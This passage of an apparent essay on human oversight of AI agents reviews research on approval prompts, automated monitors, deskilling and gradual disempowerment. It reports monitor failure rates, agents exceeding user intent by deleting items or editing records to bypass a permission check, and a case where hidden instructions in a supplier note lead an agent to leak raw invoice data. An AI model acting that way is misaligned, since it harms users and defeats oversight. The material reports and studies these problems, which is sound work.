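| Learned deference | Nothing, unless the agent chooses to wait | Low to moderate: retraining, or more data about people's aims | Become confident enough that asking no longer pays |

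## Whether required participation catches errors

A system that cannot proceed without a person clearly gives that person a real chance to stop it if they already suspect a problem, because the action waits while they investigate. Advocates of deliberate interdependence make this claim about required participation in general, but most people who receive an approval prompt suspect nothing. They have to discover the problem during the pause, and a request for a click doesn't help them find it.

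How much a person adds also depends on the other safeguards. Suppose an automated check stops a share c of dangerous actions, and a person stops a share h of those the check lets through. Together they stop

c + (1 − c)h.

A person who catches only what the check would have caught anyway has an h of zero. In the invoice example, the clerk who works out the amount separately could have a high h, while the clerk who only clicks would have one close to zero.

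### The Claude Code experiment

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most commands before it runs them. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026 as it made the change, describes an experiment comparing the two modes.

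Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it could do no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

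The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%) and approved it in the other 910. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
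| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding people to the check therefore raised detection by 0.6 percentage points and required them to answer every prompt in more than a thousand sessions.

The testers were also least useful where the check failed. If the commands the check missed had been no harder for people than the rest, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. They stopped 6, so h was about 5%, compared with 15% for the commands the check caught. Perhaps commands that look harmless to people are also harder for the check to detect. But the bigger problem was that the testers caught so few commands overall. Even if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the two together would have stopped only about 90.5% of the commands.

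The human detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many. But testers who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain some of the drop.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify changing it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a disaster would not have hurt them, and people guarding their own code may read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch it.

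The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a check could block 89% of dangerous commands by indiscriminately blocking 89% of all commands. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for 10,000 actions from its employees' work, so indiscriminate blocking probably does not explain the 89% figure.

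Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### The same check on ambiguous requests

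The automated check, auto mode, did much worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems. Each made the user's aim clear but left something else vague, such as which items to delete or how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

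Part of the trouble was that auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without calling the second model, and 36.8% of the actions went through this way. When the agent could not find a command for cleaning up old files, it would edit the underlying records directly, with much the same effect. The check also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

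Ji and colleagues say that their results do not contradict Anthropic's, because they chose difficult cases. They also published in April, four months before Anthropic's experiment, when the check had been through fewer rounds of improvement. Their test doesn't show whether people would have done better on the same actions, but it suggests that the 89% figure applies to obviously dangerous commands, and that a second reviewer may have far more to catch when the danger depends on what the user meant.

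Anthropic found something similar in its earlier tests of auto mode. The check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

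The user knows better than any reviewing model what they agreed to. So Anthropic concedes in the same account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, though few people seem to do this.

### Approval fatigue and uninformative prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They may still be reading them, since most of the commands are presumably safe. Their efforts to avoid the prompts are more telling. About 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, also cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust.

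User review fails partly because of how approval prompts are written. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that file contains.

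People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action stopped about 60% of these seven, on average. Yan's figures imply that an automated reviewer stopped about 54%, but the difference could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

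A third group wrote rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Each rule could allow that type of action, forbid it, or have the agent ask, and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this case.

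*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps. In one scenario, an agent prepares invoices for an auditor. The user has told it to send only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so the request doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's rule.

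Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. Each screen after the first added something to the one before.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
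| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. After statistical adjustment, the final rearrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers also took about twice as long with the better screens as with the basic prompt, and they rejected a few more harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and only 20 people used each screen.

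The studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues may also overstate how well people review requests, because so many of the requests were bad. Someone who sees a bad request every two or three prompts has a good reason to keep reading. Most people supervising a reliable agent will see bad requests much less often, so the Claude Code experiment, which had one per session, is probably closer to ordinary work in this respect.

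Better screens also need a machine to prepare them. The combined consequence they show comes from a monitor that records where each file's contents originated, without using the agent's own description of its work. A person who reads the monitor's report therefore relies on the monitor rather than the agent. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have seen no warning of the rest. When they let the monitor block actions by itself, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

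### Single actions and whole plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of plans, which the agent presents before starting a larger piece of work. This may be because people review requests properly when there is something worth reviewing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that the most common prompts in commercial products show little more than a raw one-line command, while plans are among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve.

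But the two kinds of request also differ in content, and users may reject them for different reasons. Someone might turn down a safe plan because they prefer another approach, forgot to mention a requirement, or changed their mind after seeing their idea written out. This participation is useful, and resembles how Fourati and colleagues describe people discovering their goals as they work, but it doesn't show that users are good at spotting dangerous steps.

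To tell whether people are catching errors, we need to know how much more often they reject a dangerous request than a safe one. A rejection rate alone doesn't show this, because a person who rejected 39% of plans at random, without reading them, would stop 39% of the dangerous ones too. In the Claude Code experiment, testers rejected 13.6% of the planted commands, whereas ordinary users reject 3% of commands, so some testers were evidently reading. Anthropic does not report an equivalent experiment with plans.

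### Committing to a judgement first

Attentive people can still miss a machine's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found this bias in tutors and members of the public who made decisions about tutoring. When an AI system gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

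Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by making people think before they can accept the machine's answer, often by requiring them to give their own answer first. In the standard experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

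When the AI was wrong, 64% of those who saw its advice immediately followed it to the wrong ingredient, compared with 48% of those in the forcing conditions. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI did best on these questions, at 49%, so forcing reversed slightly less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. Across all the questions, both groups with AI help found the right ingredient more often (56% and 57%) than people working alone (42%).

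Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not as more mentally demanding. They were slightly less keen to use them often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Designers should be careful about relying on user satisfaction, because people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people pause and think but does not show that answering first is the best way to do it.

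Committing to an answer may also make people harder to persuade when the machine is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which 27 people answered before seeing a different answer from an AI. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after allowing for whether each answer was correct. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance or assign confidence levels, but the result fits the idea that an initial judgement protects people from the machine's influence, even when that influence would help them.

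*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. After an initial look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

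Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. However, people who answered it accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less often than the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people asked about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work accurately. Overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants found the two questions together more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve their judgements.

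The design of these questions may partly explain the disappointing results. GPT-4o, which wrote the plans, also wrote the questions about assumptions and the suggested answers, although participants could enter their own. Everyone had read the AI's plan and draft before answering. Participants therefore had to respond before they could continue, but they were not asked to form a view before the AI could influence it.

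### When a person adds an independent check

Google DeepMind researchers came closer to separating the human and machine judgements in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). They used an AI system to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot were factually accurate. The system was right 87.7% of the time. People working without it were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote for each sentence. On these figures, people seem unlikely to improve much on the system's accuracy.

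However, people did better than the machine on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the machine. Using the human answers for these sentences and the machine's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the search results and quotations the machine had found, but not its conclusions, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing people the machine's verdict alongside its reasoning or confidence made them more likely to repeat its mistakes.

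The researchers chose the confidence cut-off partly because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. In a later round, practised participants no longer benefited from seeing the evidence, and seeing the full set of AI verdicts, reasoning and confidence scores made them less accurate. A system that divides work this way would need retesting as people and machines improve, and the share of work worth giving to people might shrink.

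An AI system that asks for help only in difficult cases may still not get a useful answer. Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This puts a person in charge when something may have gone wrong, but Anthropic gives no figures for how well people judge actions at that point. If they see another bare command, they may do no better than the testers did.

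A person who approves single commands based on the agent's description is therefore doing little more than signing for them. In the Claude Code experiment, this kind of approval stopped one extra dangerous command in about every 175. Requiring a cryptographic key or a renewed mandate has the same weakness if the holder looks only at what the agent presents. A prompt that includes the user's original instructions and a separate record of the agent's actions allows a partial check, limited by what that record contains.

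The evidence that required participation catches errors is strongest when people judge separately, from evidence they can inspect, and still have information the machine lacks. Their own intentions are probably the most durable example of such information. Asking a user "Which of these shared files do you want to keep?" draws on it in a way that asking them to approve a deletion command does not, although none of these studies tested that change. To find out whether people add a check in practice, a system's owner could plant errors that the automated system has already missed and count how many of them people catch.

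## Whether required participation keeps people skilled enough to take over

Somebody who stops a faulty machine may then have to do its work. Advocates of deliberate interdependence expect people to be ready for this because a system that requires their participation also keeps them in practice. They want to avoid deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over.

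### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the control of industrial plants, gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

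Automation makes it harder for people to take over, partly because they lose practice. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with very few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that fine timing deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner. The operator may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy handling. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often.

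Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. People who run a process by hand keep their predictions and recent decisions in mind, and they need time to build up this knowledge. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must act without that preparation.

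Taking over is the hardest task left to the operator. If a person has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, and the plant may need unusual handling. The operator therefore needs more skill than average when they have had the least practice.

Watching a machine does little to keep people skilled enough to take over from it. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants required operators to keep a written log, an early form of required participation, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can likewise click to approve an action without checking it.

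She also worried that the next generation of operators would never learn their skills under manual control, as the operators of the first automated plants had. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give people the fewest chances to learn.

### Supervising AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so its supervisor starts to take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code that passes its tests is correct. They then look for less evidence and get less practice at weighing it.

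Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this decline could reinforce itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next user less careful.

This position paper reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites comes from people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, or from developers who report that their own attention flagged. That evidence makes a gradual decline in supervisors' skills plausible, but it doesn't measure those skills before and after months of supervision.

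The paper proposes remedies for both the developers who build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Developers could use cognitive forcing, for example by having users record their own view first, and could group related actions so that people can judge them together. Organisations could schedule breaks, plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and stop rewarding people for sheer volume of output. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

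Most of these measures are meant to keep people attentive. The two most directly related to skill are working regularly without AI and rotating between doing the same task with and without it.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who think the mental effects are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen. They partly agree with people who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely study them closely, and that no interface makes up for an exhausting schedule.

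The remaining objection is that oversight will become obsolete once developers can train AI systems to do reliably what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences will not work well if the people giving feedback are losing their judgement. This is a good reason to keep overseers competent for now. The argument would be weaker if a future training method relied less on such feedback, although someone would still need the skill to check that the method had worked.

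### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after.

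Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

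However, the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying.

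Two other findings in the study make a simple loss of skill less likely. On days when the AI tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the rate before they had the tool. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it may mean that something besides unaided skill had changed. The doctors also still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, or about 11 per doctor per month, compared with 14 before. Such a small loss of practice seems unlikely to undo decades of experience in three months.

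Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the tool became less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors had kept their ability but were using it less carefully, and more practice might not help much. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the finding a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

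A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because an adenoma has to be confirmed by a laboratory test.

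| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, experienced (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI was removed |
| Norway, less experienced (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so a small decline is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in this group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in other cases, and that the effect may disappear once AI is removed.

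The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the many months it lasted, and their improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Several of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection but could have missed one for the same reason.

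The trial also averages each doctor's results over the whole final phase. If the doctors performed worse in their first ten cases and then recovered, the average might barely show it. Such a quick recovery would be reassuring for a hospital that planned to stop using AI, but less so for one whose system failed during a morning's appointments.

### Learning a skill with AI help

Bainbridge also worried that the next generation might never learn the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this by giving 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library new to them. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

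Participants who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who had not. That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report 17, and Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, and the difference was not statistically significant.

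The quiz tested whether people could find faults, read code and understand the ideas behind the library, but not whether they could write code, because Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure the skills needed to supervise AI-written code. The gap between developers with and without AI was largest on finding faults. Those without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which may be how they learned to recognise them.

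How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four who just had it write the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored 86%. The 12 people whose habits Shen and Tamkin linked to better learning averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the more capable or curious ones asked better questions.

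The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what the developers would remember a month later. The quiz also measures learning, whereas the colonoscopy studies mostly measure whether people keep a skill they already have. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but the people who asked may have been the ones who struggled most.

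None of this establishes that AI is eroding skills across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this would be hard to tell because experiments can measure what people learn but include few participants, while data from AI products cover many people but mainly show them using skills they already have. A company's output could therefore rise for years while its junior staff learned less than their predecessors.

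### Pilots' hands and heads

Aviation has much longer experience of automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots' manual control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised. Thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had weakened more.

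This result only partly fits Bainbridge's account. She expected the fine timing of physical skills to deteriorate, but these pilots' manual control held up well. Her concern about knowledge and awareness looks better founded. The study was small, and it varied the automation within a simulator session instead of following pilots through years of automated flying. It also can't show how well a pilot who had never flown much by hand would cope.

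The choice of what to practise seems to matter. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps following the map practises hand-flying, the skill that lasts longest anyway. To maintain the weaker skill, navigation, the pilot would also need to fly without the map. Similarly, an accounts clerk who types in payments by hand but copies the amounts from the AI system gets no practice at working out what to pay.

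### Returning some of the work to people

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An organisation that wants to do something similar with an AI system has to decide how many cases to reserve for people to handle without it.

Suppose an office handles 600 insurance claims a month and could automate all of them. Its four employees each need to process 15 claims a month manually to stay in practice, so the office must reserve 60 claims, or 10% of the work, for them. If the number of claims doubled and the staff stayed the same, the share would fall to 5%.

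The office could also cut the reserved share to 2.5% by keeping only one person. But if each person can handle at most 150 claims a month, that person could cover only a quarter of the work when the system failed. Taking over requires enough people as well as enough skill, and keeping enough people may well cost more than reserving cases for them.

The figure of 15 is invented, and the right number will depend on the task. The Polish doctors averaged about 11 unaided colonoscopies a month, and their detection rate still fell. If lack of practice caused the fall, 11 was too few. If distraction or a heavier workload caused it, reserving more cases for unaided work would not have prevented it.

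Rare cases need separate attention. Suppose 2% of the claims are especially difficult. A random selection of 60 claims a month would include 1.2 of these on average, so each employee would see one roughly every three months. The office could deliberately give people more of them, but mistakes on these claims may also do the most harm.

Organisations also need to test people without AI, since ordinary work may hide who has kept their skills. Two programmers, for example, can produce the same AI-assisted work when only one has learned from it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) compared the records of 10,419 users of a programming practice site with the entry lists of supervised contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and screening out those who used it instead of practising.

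### Simulators

People can practise on simulators instead of live work. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. To learn to spot a fault that develops over time, they need a simulator that changes over time.

For office work, a simulator may be just a set of old cases with the answers hidden. The insurance office could give each employee 15 past claims a month, including several difficult ones, and compare their decisions with what turned out to be correct. Mistakes wouldn't harm customers, and employees would get prompt feedback, which live work often doesn't provide.

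Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended using them to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. They also don't keep a person aware of the current situation. Someone who practises on last year's claims won't know that a storm this week has produced hundreds of similar claims, or that the system has been behaving oddly since Tuesday.

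Separate training poses a serious problem for the argument that AI systems should need people in order to keep them skilled. If practice on old cases and regular tests keep people competent, an owner can fully automate the live system and still have skilled staff. Required participation is better mainly when people must know what is happening in the live system at that moment. It may also be harder to neglect, since a busy manager can cancel a training session more easily than a step the system cannot run without.

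How much practice people get also depends on the kind of participation the system requires. In the invoice designs described earlier, a clerk who must work out the amount independently gets practice with every payment. A clerk who only supplies a key or clicks to approve gets almost none, even though the system needs that clerk just as much.

### When people can never match the machine

Practising a job can be worthwhile even if a machine does it better, because a person may have to take over if the machine fails. The relevant comparison is then between a practised person and an unpractised one.

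Suppose the AI system gets 1% of claims wrong, practised employees 3%, and unpractised employees 8%. Handling 60 claims a month by hand adds an average of 1.2 errors. If the system fails for a month and people handle all 600 claims, practised employees make 18 errors and unpractised ones 48. The practice prevents 30 errors, as many as it adds in 25 months. Judged by errors alone, the practice is worthwhile if the system is down for more than about one month in 25. It is more worthwhile if the AI system checks the manual claims before they go out, and less so if the office has a second system as a backup.

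The objection is correct for some systems. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, so nobody needs to take over. She thought only a reliable automatic response would do where a failure becomes dangerous within seconds. She said engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

The objection also assumes that people are there to do the machine's job, when they may only need to judge, redirect or stop it. People can sometimes do this without being able to do the job themselves. For example, a resident who couldn't design a bus network may still notice that a proposed one misses the hospital. Other kinds of oversight require the same skill as the job, so a doctor who has trouble seeing small growths will also have trouble noticing that an AI tool has missed one.

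The evidence on deskilling mostly concerns people's ability to do the task. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors found growths by themselves, and the flying study mainly measured how well pilots flew with less help. The quiz in Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment comes closest to testing judgement, since it asked people to find faults in code. Neither that experiment nor the colonoscopy studies tested whether people could stop or redirect a system that was going wrong.

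Bainbridge doubted that practice could always preserve people's ability to judge a computer's decisions. If the computer processes more information than a person can, and uses more precise criteria, nobody can check each decision as it happens. A person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task when the computer is used because human judgement was not good enough. Practice by hand may then keep people able to run a simpler version of the process, but not to evaluate the computer's version.

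Where people can still follow the machine's reasoning, they may be able to stay good judges of its work without doing that work by hand. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who questioned the AI's code did well on the quiz even though they hadn't written all of the code themselves. If a larger experiment that assigned people to each way of working found the same result, an organisation could set aside time for staff to question and explain some of the machine's decisions, and have them handle a smaller number of cases alone.

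## Whether being needed gives people leverage

People who can take over from a machine may still have no say in how its owner uses it. Advocates of deliberate interdependence hope to give them one through leverage, the ability to influence an outcome by withholding, or threatening to withhold, a contribution others need. A firm that needs workers has to offer terms they will accept, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to pay and serve. If either asks too much, people can refuse. When a machine does the same work, the institution no longer has to attend to people's interests and loses little when they refuse.

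### The Turing Trap and a reply

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power, both at work and in politics. He distinguishes automation, which replaces what people do, from augmentation, which lets them do new things. Jet engines, for example, let each pilot carry passengers much further, and demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but the recipients would be badly placed to resist a later decision to leave them with nothing. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power would have no way to get it back.

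His explanation is that no single person can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, and employees cannot legally transfer ownership of what is in their heads. The economic theory of incomplete contracts (contracts that cannot settle everything in advance) predicts that whoever controls an indispensable asset will get more income and a say in decisions. Once a company has put the knowledge into a machine, the company can own, copy and concentrate it.

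Brynjolfsson's argument offers only partial support for deliberate interdependence. He defends work in which people contribute something the machine lacks, whereas an imposed need may rest only on a person holding a password, which a manager can reassign in an afternoon. His remedies also leave firms free to choose their technology and how they use it. He wants the US to stop taxing labour more heavily than capital and to support training, without slowing AI down.

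Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply in Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that replacing human skills can help most workers if the skills are rare. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and firms hire only the minority of workers who can do the first one well. If AI does the first task cheaply enough, everyone else can do the second, so total wages can rise and inequality can fall.

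London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps now find the route for anyone with a phone. Agrawal and colleagues report that taxi drivers' wages fell as a result, but that many more people could drive passengers. The US had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

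The example shows that sometimes only a few workers are hard to replace, and that many others can benefit when those few become replaceable. But the firms in the model still need somebody to do the second task, and a self-driving car does both. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI may have enough market power to keep the gains. Even if far more people find work, each may have less leverage, since a company can easily replace one driver among two million.

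### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the economy to states and culture. It calls an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Some of this alignment is explicit, meaning that people deliberately steer the institution by voting, striking or boycotting. The rest is implicit and comes from the institution's need for people. For example, a government that needs an educated workforce has a reason to build schools even if nobody votes for them.

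Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Losing it would also weaken explicit control, because a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs. They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that destroys its followers has usually died out with them, but it could last much longer if AI systems kept spreading it.

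This could happen without any AI system seeking power, since firms and ministries could replace people one job at a time for ordinary reasons such as cost and competition. However, the argument rests on historical examples and reasoning about incentives, and nobody has measured how much of people's influence comes from institutions needing them. Kulveit and colleagues call for better measures, such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

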